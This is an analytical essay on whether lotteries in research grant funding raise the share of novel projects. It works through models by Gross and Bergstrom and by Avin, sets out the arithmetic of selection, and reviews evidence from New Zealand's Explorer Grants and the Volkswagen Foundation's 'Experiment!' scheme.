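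For example, suppose a researcher is certain that a hypothesis is true, everyone else gives it a probability of r, and an experiment would settle the matter. Under the scoring rule that Gross and Bergstrom use in their numerical example, proof that the hypothesis is true is worth (1 − r)² to each colleague, and proof that it is false is worth r². The researcher expects the first result, so the expected value of publishing is (1 − r)². Grant reviewers allow for both results, so for them the value is

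r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

If colleagues give the hypothesis a 10% chance, the experiment is worth 0.81 to the researcher and 0.09 to the reviewers. If they give it a 50% chance, it is worth 0.25 to both. So the researcher would much rather test the unlikely hypothesis, but the reviewers strongly prefer to fund the one with a 50% chance. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were in roughly the researcher's position in 1984, when they proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that many colleagues were sceptical, although the idea was fairly simple to test.

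When experiments are less conclusive, researchers also have reason to avoid questions their colleagues consider almost settled, because those colleagues would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

The model offers one explanation for why journals seem kinder to novelty than funders do. It also suggests that a funder's instructions matter. Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars, in a field where 70% of scientists are sure there is none and 30% are sure there is. Learning that you were wrong is worth 1, and learning that you were right is worth 0. If reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, they value the experiment at zero, because each of them is already sure of the answer. If they consider what the whole field would learn, the 70% expect to see 30% of their colleagues corrected, and the 30% expect to see 70% corrected.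 The average value is then

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A funder could therefore make controversial questions more attractive by asking reviewers to judge the value to the field. Gross and Bergstrom add that panel meetings may help, because discussion reveals where scientists disagree. Meetings also carry the risk that criticism spreads through the group, so a funder would have to weigh the two.

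The model compares questions of equal importance and leaves out competition between applicants. Gross and Bergstrom present it as a description of incentives, not a judgement on whether those incentives are good for science. If colleagues give a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and their judgement is sound, nine out of ten such hypotheses will be false, however certain the researchers who propose them are.

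### When is a low score a mistake?

The novelty penalty is a "bias", in the sense of an error, only if novel proposals are worth more than reviewers think, or if the funder values a spread of outcomes that scoring each project separately leaves out.

Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are worth less on average, but they doubt it. One of their reasons is that novel projects should vary more in their true worth, so accurate reviewers would have given them more varied scores than they did. This argument is weak, because reviewers can all recognise that a project will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly, and still give it the same low score.

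Published work gives some support to the idea that the results of novel research vary widely. Wang cites two studies, one by Uzzi and colleagues and one by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan that analysed a million articles, as evidence that novel papers are more likely than others to be very highly cited. Unconventional work also tends to gain recognition slowly, so Wang's own test, which counts only two or three years of citations, may undervalue it. But these studies cover only published papers. Projects that fail completely often don't produce one, so the average value of novel proposals could be much lower than that of novel papers.

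Funders can test whether panels are too cautious by funding some proposals that reviewers ranked below the funding line and comparing the results with those of proposals above it. Wang describes something similar, in which one of the NIH's institutes used extra money from an American stimulus law to fund 165 grants that had missed the line. These showed no clear difference in citation impact per dollar from 458 grants that had cleared it. This suggests that panels distinguish poorly between proposals near the line, but the comparison did not separate novel proposals from conventional ones.

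Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to test whether caution is excessive, using about 103,000 periods of NIH grant funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, including the gap between its most and least cited papers and how far the work departed from the researcher's earlier topics. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. But more novel grants were more likely to be renewed. Every grant had already passed one review and produced results, so this doesn't contradict the penalty for novel first-time proposals. It does show that a funder can penalise risk without penalising novelty.

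They give two reasons for thinking the risk penalty is too large. First, the penalty was larger for new researchers and tended to be larger in novel areas, where funders know least and so can learn most from taking a chance. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often.

Neither reason is conclusive. A panel that knows little about a researcher may sensibly give more weight to the results of the first grant, which would also make the penalty steeper for newcomers. The patent result compares averages, and if risky grants vary more in quality, those that pass will be better on average even when the panel holds every grant to the same standard. The data don't include unsuccessful applications, so some of the missing renewals may be ones that researchers never applied for.

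Reviewers could also judge every proposal correctly and still give the funder the wrong set of projects. Suppose a safe project is certain to produce 5 units of value, while a novel one has a 10% chance of producing 40 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project produces 4 units on average, so reviewers are right to rank it lower, and a funder that wants the largest total should agree with them. But a funder that needs one large success, such as a vaccine that works, will never get it from safe projects. Ten novel projects would give it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of at least one success.

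That figure is correct only if the projects succeed or fail independently. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may all fail together, and the chance of any success could be as low as 10%. Reviewers who score one proposal at a time can't account for this risk, because it depends on which other projects the funder supports.

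## When can a lottery raise the share of novel research?

A lottery can't account for this risk either, because a fair draw ignores how the winning projects fit together. It also gives every proposal in the fundable pool the same chance, so the winners are on average as novel as the pool. A lottery therefore has a selection effect in favour of novelty only if novel proposals make up a larger share of the pool than of the proposals the panel would have funded from its ranking. Otherwise, any gain has to come from an application effect, meaning a change in what researchers submit.

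### How large is the effect?

The size of the selection effect follows from simple arithmetic:

expected novel share = (grants by ranking × novel share among them + grants by draw × novel share in the pool) ÷ all grants

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are novel, and can award 10 grants. Its reviewers score novel proposals lower, so only one of the top 10 is novel. The table compares this result with three lotteries.

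| Procedure | Grants by ranking | Grants by draw | Pool for the draw | Expected novel grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel ranking | 10 | 0 | None | 1 |
| Tie-break lottery | 8 | 2 | 8 proposals, 1 novel | 1.05 |
| Draw for every grant | 0 | 10 | 40 proposals, 6 novel | 1.5 |
| Draw for every grant, after screening that doesn't penalise novelty | 0 | 10 | 40 proposals, 8 novel | 2 |

The tie-break lottery barely changes the share of novel projects. If 10% of the first eight grants still go to novel projects, that makes 0.8 on average, and drawing the last two by lot adds 2 × 1/8, or 0.25, for a total of 1.05.

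The draw for every grant funds more novel research because a deduction for novelty matters less when the threshold is low. A good novel proposal can lose some points and still count as fundable, but only an exceptional one can lose the same points and still finish in the top 10. If scores follow a bell curve and reviewers take 0.4 standard deviations off every novel proposal, the results for the ranking and the pool are close to the figures in the table. If reviewers take off a full standard deviation, the ranking funds about 0.3 novel projects on average and the draw funds about 0.7.

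Even so, the draw funds fewer than the two novel projects expected if novelty had no effect on selection. In the table's third row, 30% of the novel proposals pass the screening, compared with 42.5% of the others, and the draw cannot fund proposals that failed. Shaw describes a similar objection by Lee, Grant and Erosheva, who argue that lotteries come too late to remove the biases that make peer review unfair.

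A draw can also reduce novelty. If the panel in the example would have funded two novel projects, drawing from the same pool would cut the expected number to 1.5. This could happen in practice, as in the Swiss SINERGIA scheme, where novel scientists were most common among the applications with the worst and the best grades. A draw among those with middling grades would therefore have favoured conventional teams.

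These figures are averages over many rounds. In the draw from 40 proposals, the number of novel winners has a standard deviation of about 1. About 15% of such draws would fund no novel projects, and slightly more than half would fund no more novel projects than the ranking did. A funder would need about 16 rounds for an average of 1.5 novel winners to be two standard errors above 1, so it would learn very little from one or two rounds of a small scheme.

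A lottery could raise the novel share more by encouraging novel applications than the funder would by making its screening neutral. Suppose researchers submit 30 novel proposals out of 100 instead of 20, and reviewers pass novel and other proposals at the same rates as before. The novel share of the pool then rises from 15% to about 23%, and awarding every grant by lottery would fund 2.3 novel projects on average. But we can't tell from this arithmetic whether researchers would respond this way.

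### What does the draw cost in quality?

Reviewers' rankings contain some information, and a draw throws part of it away. How much this matters depends on how closely scores track quality. Suppose both follow a bell curve, and let c be the correlation between them. The top 10% of proposals have scores averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 40% average 0.97. Replacing the top 10 with a random 10 from the top 40 therefore lowers the expected quality of the funded projects by

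c × (1.75 − 0.97), or about 0.8c standard deviations.

The funder loses 0.8 standard deviations if scores are perfect, 0.4 if their correlation with quality is 0.5, and nothing if they are pure noise. The lowest reliability that Hesselberg and colleagues found for averaged reviews was 0.50. That allows a correlation with quality of at most about 0.7, so the loss would be at most about 0.55. The true correlation could be much lower, because reliability measures only how much reviewers agree, and they can agree on a wrong score.

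A tie-break lottery lowers quality far less. If a funder draws lots among the proposals ranked 9 to 16 to award the last two of ten grants, the average quality of all ten winners falls by only about 0.03 standard deviations, even if review scores measure quality perfectly. The loss is small because the draw changes hardly any decisions, which is also why it does little to increase novelty.

Feliciani and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated panels judging 100 proposals. Each proposal's score was the panel's judgement under ideal conditions, plus random error and a bias towards some feature that should not count. They use gender as their example, but the calculation would be the same for novelty. Tie-break lotteries gave almost the same results as a panel and corrected almost none of the bias. Drawing lots for every grant corrected much more of it, but the results were further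 from the ideal judgement. When a jury picked some winners directly and left the rest to chance, the results were much like a panel's if chance decided 10% of awards, and much like those of a full draw if it decided 90%.

### Avin's simulation of a research field

The best-known model in favour of lotteries supports a bolder claim, that random selection can produce more valuable science overall. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2017) represents a research field as a landscape of squares, where each square is a possible project and neighbouring squares are similar projects. A square's height represents how significant the project's results would be. The computer places hills of random size at random locations.

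Each simulated year has four steps:

1. Scientists whose grants have ended add the height of their square to the field's total. Grants last between two and seven years.
2. These scientists move to the highest neighbouring square, if it is higher than their own, and apply for another grant.
3. New scientists apply from random squares.
4. The funder picks enough applicants to replace the grants that ended. About one in five succeeds.

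Avin compared several ways of choosing applicants. An ideal funder always picks the applicants on the highest squares, which no real funder could do. The simulated peer reviewers also pick the applicants on the highest squares, but they can see only those within two squares of a past or present project and reject any applicant farther away. Another rule keeps renewing the original scientists' grants and funds nobody new. The lottery picks at random from all applicants.

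The landscape also changes as scientists work on it. A completed project's square drops to zero, because a discovery counts only once. In some runs, a major discovery lowered the squares around it and created a new hill elsewhere. Avin averaged the results of five 50-year runs for each rule.

On large landscapes, the lottery accumulated much more significance than peer review. When major discoveries could reshape the landscape, the lottery did about as well as the ideal funder. Peer review kept funding projects close to earlier ones, where researchers had already found the best results, while the lottery continued to fund work in unexplored areas. Peer review improved when Avin let reviewers see further across the landscape.

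Some of Avin's assumptions strongly favour the lottery. The simulated reviewers reject every unfamiliar proposal, whereas reviewers in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues only gave very novel proposals lower scores. Avin uses that experiment to justify the two-square limit but acknowledges that all-or-nothing vision is simplistic. New applicants also start at random squares, which gives the lottery many unusual ideas to choose from. Real newcomers often train under people already in the field, and Avin accepts that random starting points are probably unrealistic. All the simulated scientists are equally able, so the lottery never funds an incompetent one. The simulated lottery also has no screening stage, unlike the lotteries that funders have run.

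The simulation shows that a lottery could help in a large, mostly unexplored field where reviewers cannot judge unfamiliar work, but Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

Avin also tested a mixed rule that gave half the places to the best proposals reviewers could see and drew the other half from those they couldn't. It still did better than peer review when reviewers could see four or five squares away. In the example of 100 proposals, a funder could do something similar by awarding eight grants by ranking and drawing the other two from the six novel proposals in the pool. With the same 10% novel share among the first eight, this would fund 2.8 novel projects on average, more than any lottery in the table. But the gain comes from reserving places for novel work, so the funder would support just as many novel projects if a panel chose the two winners from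 those six proposals.

Giving novel proposals extra tickets would also raise their share of grants. With two tickets each, the six novel proposals in the pool of 40 would win about 2.4 of the ten grants on average. Feliciani and colleagues found no funder that had run such a weighted lottery. Both methods require someone to decide which proposals are novel, and they give applicants a reason to exaggerate how novel their work is.

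### Would a lottery save researchers' time?

A separate argument for lotteries is that they reduce the effort researchers waste on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest. Each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. A good idea is easier to write up well, so a strong proposal signals a valuable project. The researcher chooses the amount of work that maximises

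chance of funding × (value of the project + private reward) − cost of writing that is not recovered

The private reward is whatever the grant brings besides the science, such as prestige or promotion. Writing a proposal also sharpens researchers' ideas, and in the paper's numerical examples this benefit offsets a third of the effort of writing. The examples use illustrative values rather than data.

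As the funding rate falls, the average value of the funded projects rises because only the best ideas get through, but in the examples the wasted effort rises faster. If review is perfect and the funder can support only one of many proposals, the waste approaches the full value of the winning project, leaving science no better off. Private rewards such as promotion make this worse, because researchers will work hard on proposals to earn them even when science loses more from that work than it gains from the project. Noisy review helps at low funding rates, since researchers gain little by polishing a proposal if reviewers can't tell good from excellent.

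In a lottery, researchers compete only for a place in the pool. Suppose 45% of proposals enter the pool and the funder can pay for 15%. A place in the pool is worth a third of a grant, so researchers put in a third of the effort they would in a competition that funded the top 45% outright. There are also a third as many grants, so the wasted effort per grant is the same in both cases. In the model, the lottery is therefore as efficient as the competition that funds 45%, however few proposals the lottery funds. But its projects are worth less on average than those a strict ranking would pick.

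The evidence that researchers behave like this is mixed. Gross and Bergstrom note that after an Australian funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. This fits the idea that effort depends on the prize rather than the form. But Larue's *Funding Research Randomly* cites a New Zealand survey in which most applicants to a lottery scheme said they had not spent less time writing. The model describes long-running competitions in which researchers have learned how much effort is worthwhile, so the survey result may only mean that habits are slow to change.

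The contest model doesn't distinguish novel ideas from conventional ones, and it assumes the range of ideas stays the same. Gross and Bergstrom mention that a lottery might encourage researchers with unconventional views to apply, or discourage those who did well under the old system. A lower bar might also help researchers who have no preliminary data yet, but the model doesn't show this.

A more common worry is that lotteries attract weak applications. When applying takes effort and review is accurate, weak candidates have good reason not to apply. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, used a change in how the European Research Council divided its budget among fields to study the effect of noisier evaluation. When the noise in a field's evaluation rose by one standard deviation, its applications rose by 0.4 standard deviations.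 A lottery adds noise deliberately, so it could have a similar effect, though the study did not test one. Reviewers can screen out the worst of the extra applications, but they still have to read them. If applications of every kind rose in the same proportion, the share of novel ones would not change.

### Is it fair to choose research by lot?

The philosophical case for lotteries mostly concerns fairness and cost. Louis Larue's *Funding Research Randomly* (2026) compares panel review, a full lottery and a partial lottery on four criteria: how well they select the best applications, what they cost, whether they are impartial and whether they are fair. Larue concludes that a partial lottery offers the best balance. Novelty is not one of the criteria, so a funder could accept the argument without expecting more novel projects.

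Critics object that a lottery is unfair to the best applicants, who may lose to weaker ones. Larue starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. In research funding, the proposals most likely to produce the best science have the strongest claims, so review by a perfect panel with enough money would be fairest. Real panels have too little money and often can't agree on how to rank good proposals. Larue therefore thinks that once reviewers have removed the poor proposals, giving the rest equal chances is fairer than using a falsely precise ranking.

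This is persuasive for proposals that reviewers can't separate, but it doesn't justify putting every fundable proposal into the same draw, because reviewers may be able to recognise a few outstanding ones. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that drawing from everything above a threshold can fund a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. The threshold is also arbitrary. In the pool of 40, the proposal ranked 40th has a 25% chance and the one ranked 41st has none. Taken literally, Broome's principle seems to favour giving stronger proposals better odds. Gross and Bergstrom analysed a lottery that does this, with several tiers, and found that it wastes less effort than a competition but more than a draw with equal chances.

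*Lotteries make science fairer* (2020) argues that lotteries make science as a whole fairer by spreading the benefits of being a scientist more evenly, even though a draw is no fairer than peer review as a procedure.

In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) objects that lotteries discard information that a better procedure could use. Supporters of lotteries often assume that some projects are too new to assess, or that many are equally good. Bedessem replies that almost every project is linked to other work through its methods, tools and questions, and that these links are evidence of its value. For example, when George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes in a bread mould in 1941, they chose to work with vitamins that also interested food companies. A small panel of specialists might overlook such links, so Bedessem suggests letting all researchers,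 and perhaps members of the public, vote on projects.

Bedessem is probably right that few projects are impossible to assess. But even if useful information exists, a funder may not be able to collect it at a reasonable cost. Voting could also be worse for novelty than a panel. Bedessem accepts that some rare subjects might disappear under voting if the people who study them could not convince researchers in other fields of their value.

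The last major objection is that funders who draw lots avoid responsibility for their decisions. *Lottery proposals* (Nauta, 2026) complains that funding agencies increasingly discourage expert judgement and that science will suffer. A public funder may also find it hard to explain to a government why it left an award to chance. But it can defend its decision to use a draw, and a draw held in public is hard to rig.

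Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023), in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, defend lotteries more carefully, drawing on the political theorist Peter Stone. A draw picks a winner without using any reasons, so it excludes bad ones, such as an applicant's gender or nationality, along with good ones. It therefore makes sense when the options are about equally good, no good reason remains for preferring one of them, and bad reasons might otherwise determine the choice.

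This defence fits a funder that wants to stop its reviewers from penalising novelty, but not one that wants more novel work. For the second funder, novelty is a good reason to prefer one proposal to another, but it doesn't affect the odds in a draw with equal chances.

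## What did the lotteries in New Zealand and at the Volkswagen Foundation show?

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the government's principal funder of health research, became the first major government funder to award research grants partly by chance. The council wanted to fund more novel work. It explained in the NZ Herald that highly innovative applications had kept missing its funding line because reviewers thought them too risky or unconventional. So it created Explorer Grants, small grants for "transformative" ideas at an early stage. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, which has also tried distributed review, added a draw to a similar scheme in 2017.

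Both schemes also use short, anonymous proposals and explicitly ask for bold ideas. If they fund unusual research, that may be mostly because of these features rather than the lottery.

### How proposals enter the New Zealand draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) describe grants of up to NZ$150,000 over two years. Applicants write up to three pages on why the research is transformative, two on whether it is viable and one on how it could advance the health of Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people. They must not name themselves or their institution. They don't need preliminary data, and the council does not want ideas that are developed enough for its ordinary grants.

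Three assessors read each proposal and vote on three criteria:

- The research is transformative if it could overturn existing theories or open up a new field. The guidelines add that such research may be hard to accept, probably lacks supporting data and is not simply the next step in current work.
- It is viable if the methods and research environment are suitable and the team can make enough progress within the grant.
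- It is likely to advance Māori health.

A proposal enters the fundable pool if at least two of the three assessors agree that it meets all three criteria. Assessors don't score or rank proposals. The council then puts the pool in random order and offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out. The council's governing body makes the final decision and considers government priorities, so in principle it could overrule the draw.

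The 2026 round dropped a committee meeting. In the rounds just before it, a proposal went straight into the pool only if all three assessors approved it. The committee met online to discuss some of the others and added those that won a majority. Now approval from two of the three assessors is enough, as in the scheme's early years. This should help proposals that divide the assessors, especially if discussion spreads criticism, as an experiment by Lane and colleagues suggests it does.

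The council also narrowed the scheme's scope, and now gives priority to research that improves healthcare delivery, could lead to a commercial product, develops clinicians as researchers or helps to meet the government's health targets. It excludes basic research only on biological mechanisms, unless the applicant can show how the work would improve health or the health system. This fits poorly with a search for ideas that overturn theories, because someone with a new idea about a mechanism may not yet know how it could be used.

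Assessors seem to interpret "transformative" broadly. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* describes seven winners from 2026. One will test the idea that mast cells, a type of immune cell, drive endometriosis. Another will build an online directory of healthcare providers that welcome older LGBT people. A measure that captures the novelty of a new hypothesis about a disease could easily miss the novelty of a new service.

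### The draw made few of the decisions

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, give the results of the first seven rounds.

| Year | Applications | Rejected by assessors | Fundable pool | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
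| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 86 | 56 |

Assessors rejected 308 of the 338 unsuccessful proposals, or 91%. The other 30 lost in the draw, 14 of them in the first year. In 2016 and 2018 the council funded every proposal in the pool, so chance did not affect the results.

If a panel had ranked the same pools instead of drawing lots, it could have changed at most 19 of the 56 grants over all seven rounds, and would probably have changed fewer. In 2013 it could have chosen three different winners, but in 2017 it could have replaced only two of the eleven, because only two proposals in the pool had lost.

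If Explorer Grants do fund unusual research, the main reason is therefore probably the instructions to applicants and assessors. Assessors vote directly on whether an idea is transformative, and they can't see the applicant's record. A funder could copy both features without holding a draw. But assessors may not always recognise a transformative idea. They rejected 78% of the applications, and the published figures don't show how many they found too conventional and how many they found unworkable.

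### Does winning the draw make researchers more productive?

The draw also let researchers test how funding affects later work, because chance alone separated the winners from the losers. Grant winners normally differ from losers in other ways, so comparing their later work doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers from the New Zealand pool for an average of 3.8 years. They report rate ratios, which are the winners' rate of output divided by the losers', so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

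| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The best estimate is that winning made almost no difference, but the intervals are wide. The publication result is compatible with winners producing anything from a third fewer papers than losers to 39% more. In a summary from HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, co-author Philip Clarke calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. HERC is now working with the British Academy, whose small-grants lottery should provide more evidence.

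A small effect would not be surprising. The grants are worth about US$100,000, and researchers who lose may find money elsewhere or do some of the work anyway.

This experiment tests the effect of funding on applicants who have already passed the screening. It can't show whether a lottery picks more novel work than a panel, because the winners and losers came from the same pool and their proposals were, on average, equally novel. Researchers could use the New Zealand draw to test whether winners go on to publish more novel papers than losers, but Barnett and colleagues counted papers and citations, which don't measure novelty.

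### Most applicants carried on as before

Since the draw decided so little, a larger effect on novelty would have to come from applicants proposing different research. The survey by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence on this from New Zealand. The council invited all 325 people who applied between 2013 and 2019 to take part, and 126 answered.

Of the applicants who answered, 69% said the lottery had not affected how they approached or wrote their application, 25% said it had and 6% were unsure. When asked about the time they spent, 75% said the lottery had made no difference, 16% said they spent less and 5% said they spent more. The typical applicant estimated that the application took ten days.

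A quarter is not a trivial share, but some of these applicants may have only described the same idea differently, because the question covered both the approach and the writing. One applicant said they had focused on showing that the project was transformative because they knew nobody would rank the proposals. That focus could be a response to the criteria as much as to the lottery. The survey also missed anyone who had decided not to apply because of the lottery, and it could not count how many people had applied only because of the lottery.

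Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants saved little time because they still had to convince reviewers before they could enter the draw. Gross and Bergstrom's contest model also suggests small savings, because it assumes that effort depends on what a place in the pool is worth. In New Zealand, 65% of the proposals in the pool won, so a place was worth about two thirds of a grant and applicants had little incentive to put less effort into their proposals. A lottery with lower odds of winning might save more time.

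Most respondents accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants (63% in favour, 25% against), but they were almost evenly split on using it for other grants (40% in favour, 37% against). Ten respondents suggested funding outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest.

These figures probably overstate support, because winners were both more likely to answer the survey and more likely to accept the draw. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of the winners answered, compared with 24% of those whom assessors had rejected. Of those who answered, 78% of the winners found a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, compared with 44% of the rejected applicants.

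### How the Volkswagen Foundation ran "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme ran from 2013 to 2021 and offered up to €120,000 for up to 18 months. Röbbecke and Simon (2023) describe the scheme in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*. Researchers in the natural sciences, engineering and life sciences could apply if they had a doctorate and worked in Germany. They sent an anonymous outline of at most three pages and a one-page assessment of their own idea. The foundation wanted ideas so new that the applicants had done no preliminary work on them, and it accepted that projects might fail.

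Foundation staff drew up a shortlist, and a jury of eight to ten researchers from several countries, recruited as generalists rather than specialists, then met to choose the winners. But a generalist jury doesn't necessarily favour novelty. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, outsiders were no kinder to novel proposals in particular.

From 2017, the foundation drew as many proposals by lot as the jury had chosen. Walsweer, in *Give Chance a Chance*, gives the numbers for the first draw:

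1. The foundation received 594 applications, and staff shortlisted 119.
2. The jury rejected 34 of these, which left 85.
3. It chose 17 of the 85 for funding. One juror secured a grant for a proposal against the others' votes, using a wild card that worked like a golden ticket.
4. All 85 proposals went into a lottery drum, including the 17 that had already won.
5. The foundation drew 17 numbers. Five belonged to proposals that the jury had chosen, so the draw added 12 winners and brought the total to 29.

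Two later accounts confirm that the jury's choices also went into the lottery drum. One is Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. The other is *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a report by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, on a talk by Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme. Including the jury's choices let the foundation fairly compare 17 proposals drawn at random from the whole pool of 85 with the 17 the jury preferred.

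The Volkswagen Foundation doubled the number of grants when it introduced the draw, so the jury could choose about as many projects as before and the draw funded extra ones. A funder with a fixed budget would have to give up some of its jury's choices to make room for a draw, and the foundation's results don't show what would be lost.

The jury admitted most shortlisted proposals to the lottery (71% in 2017), so a small penalty for novelty would probably have kept few of them out. Röbbecke and Simon (2020) report that jury members wanted to give as many applicants as possible a chance, partly out of fairness.

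Staff rejected 475 of the 594 applications in 2017 (80%) before they reached the jury. Mutz and colleagues question whether staff could do this consistently, and call for checks on the reliability and fairness of this first stage. If staff dismissed unusual ideas too quickly, those ideas had no chance in the draw. In all, 86% of applications were eliminated before the draw, compared with 78% in New Zealand.

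### Did the lottery attract bolder applications?

Röbbecke and Simon give the number of applications and grants for every round. The pandemic delayed the 2020 round until 2021.

| Year | Selection | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Jury | 704 | 13 | 1.8% |
| 2014 | Jury | 630 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 2015 | Jury | 425 | 17 | 4.0% |
| 2016 | Jury | 544 | 18 | 3.3% |
| 2017 | Jury and draw | 594 | 29 | 4.9% |
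| 2018 | Jury and draw | 645 | 37 | 5.7% |
| 2019 | Jury and draw | 685 | 33 | 4.8% |
| 2021 | Jury and draw | 824 | 18 | 2.2% |

The average number of applications per round rose 19%, from 576 before the lottery began to 687 afterwards. The lottery may have attracted some of the extra applicants, but so may the larger number of grants. Applications had already begun to rise in 2016, and the first round, which had no lottery, attracted more than any other except the last. These numbers don't show whether the ideas became bolder.

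Röbbecke and Simon also surveyed the winners from 2013 to 2019, and 123 of the 165 answered. Of these, 77% thought lotteries encourage applications for risky research, and 74% thought they give such research a better chance. But 70% feared lotteries could lead funders to choose weaker projects, and 53% thought a grant won by lot might bring less prestige.

These are opinions about lotteries in general. About 50 of the respondents had won their grants before the draw existed, and the researchers lacked the resources to survey rejected applicants. The New Zealand survey is better evidence of how a lottery affects applications than winners' beliefs about other people, because it asked applicants about their own behaviour. Only a quarter of them said the lottery had changed their approach.

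Knoke's article for the foundation gives more favourable figures. For example, 84% thought lotteries encourage risky applications, and 80% saw better chances for risky research. These figures match the interim results that Röbbecke and Simon published in 2020, which came from only 25 winners of the 2017 round. In that smaller group, 56% feared lower quality, compared with 70% of the full sample.

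There is better evidence that the scheme as a whole reached projects that other funders would have turned down. In the Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, Simon recalls asking winners whether any well-known public funder would have supported their project. All said no, mainly because they had not yet published on the idea. Many were not outsiders, since 72% of those who answered the 2019 survey had already won external funding. One life scientist told the researchers that applicants to other funders always build a safe component into their projects.

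Winners may have exaggerated, though, because they knew that the foundation wanted risky research. Participants at a VolkswagenStiftung (2021) workshop on the scheme raised this problem and also discussed whether "Experiment!" attracted a particular type of scientist. The interviews were mainly with winners from 2017 to 2019, some chosen by the jury and some by lot. Since they all gave the same answer, the jury seems to have picked projects without other options too. Short outlines and the lack of any demand for earlier results may explain this better than the draw does, but we can't tell from the interviews, because the scheme already included a draw in those years.

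It is also unclear how risky the projects were. In the 2019 survey, about a third of the 2017 winners said they had met their goals, and two thirds said they had partly met them. Hardly any reported failing outright, which is surprising for a scheme that invited failure. The winners may have been reluctant to admit failure, or counted any useful result as partial success. Or the jury and staff may have preferred ideas that were unusual but fairly likely to work.

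### Were the drawn winners different?

According to Knoke, women won one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. Röbbecke and Simon found a similar change among the winners who answered their survey, from 8 women out of 48 to 19 out of 75. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The winners also became younger. Among men, the share under 40 rose from about 33% to 54%, and among women it rose from 13% to 37%, although the 13% was only one woman out of eight. Career stage changed only slightly. Postdoctoral researchers and junior professors went from about 42% to 47% of the winners, while full professors stayed at about 40%.

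These figures compare the years before and after the draw began. Because the later winners include those the jury chose, the figures don't show how drawn winners differed from the jury's choices. Other changes could also have affected the figures. Knoke reports that more women took part in the last rounds, but DORA's account describes the mix of applicants as largely unchanged.

The foundation's explanation is that the draw helped early-career researchers, among whom women are more common. The proposals were anonymous, so the jury could not deliberately favour professors, but it might have favoured something experienced researchers tend to do well, such as writing a persuasive outline. A random draw would reduce that advantage, but would not remove any advantage they had in passing the staff and jury screening.

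The difference most relevant to novelty is in which subjects were funded. Walsweer explains that a jury of about ten could not cover every field, and that niche subjects sometimes had nobody to argue for them. Bischler reported that once the foundation used the draw, small fields won a share of grants closer to their share of applications. A lottery should have this effect if juries overlook unfamiliar subjects. But DORA's account gives no figures, so this is only modest evidence that the draw funded a wider spread of topics. It is hardly any evidence that the draw funded newer ideas, because a project in a small field can be routine.

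The drawn projects do not seem to have produced less. Bischler told Knoke that 60% of the winners in each group had published results and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. She later told DORA's members that the winners in both groups had also done about equally well in their careers and later funding. She concludes that the foundation did not sacrifice quality for diversity.

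This is encouraging but weak evidence. The four rounds with a draw produced 117 grants, so each group had only around 50 or 60. With groups that small, the comparison could easily miss a true difference of well over 10 percentage points in the share who published. Whether a project led to any publication is also a poor measure of how good its results were. Röbbecke herself warns in the foundation's interview that publications are a limited measure for risky projects, because they often appear long after the grant ends and a failed project can still be useful to later research.

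If equal output did reflect equal quality, it would mean the jury could not tell which fundable projects would do best. That would remove the main objection to drawing lots among them, but it would not mean the drawn projects were more novel.

### The comparison that would have tested novelty

The foundation's records could answer the question fairly directly if someone scored the novelty of all 85 proposals in the 2017 pool and compared the jury's 17 choices with the other 68. If the jury's choices were less novel, a random draw from the whole pool would, on average, fund more novel work than the jury did. The comparison would cover only the last stage of selection, because the staff and jury had already removed the other applications.

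One round would reveal only a large difference. If novelty scores vary about equally in both groups, the jury's choices would have to differ from the rest by more than half a standard deviation on average for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling four rounds of the same size would halve that threshold.

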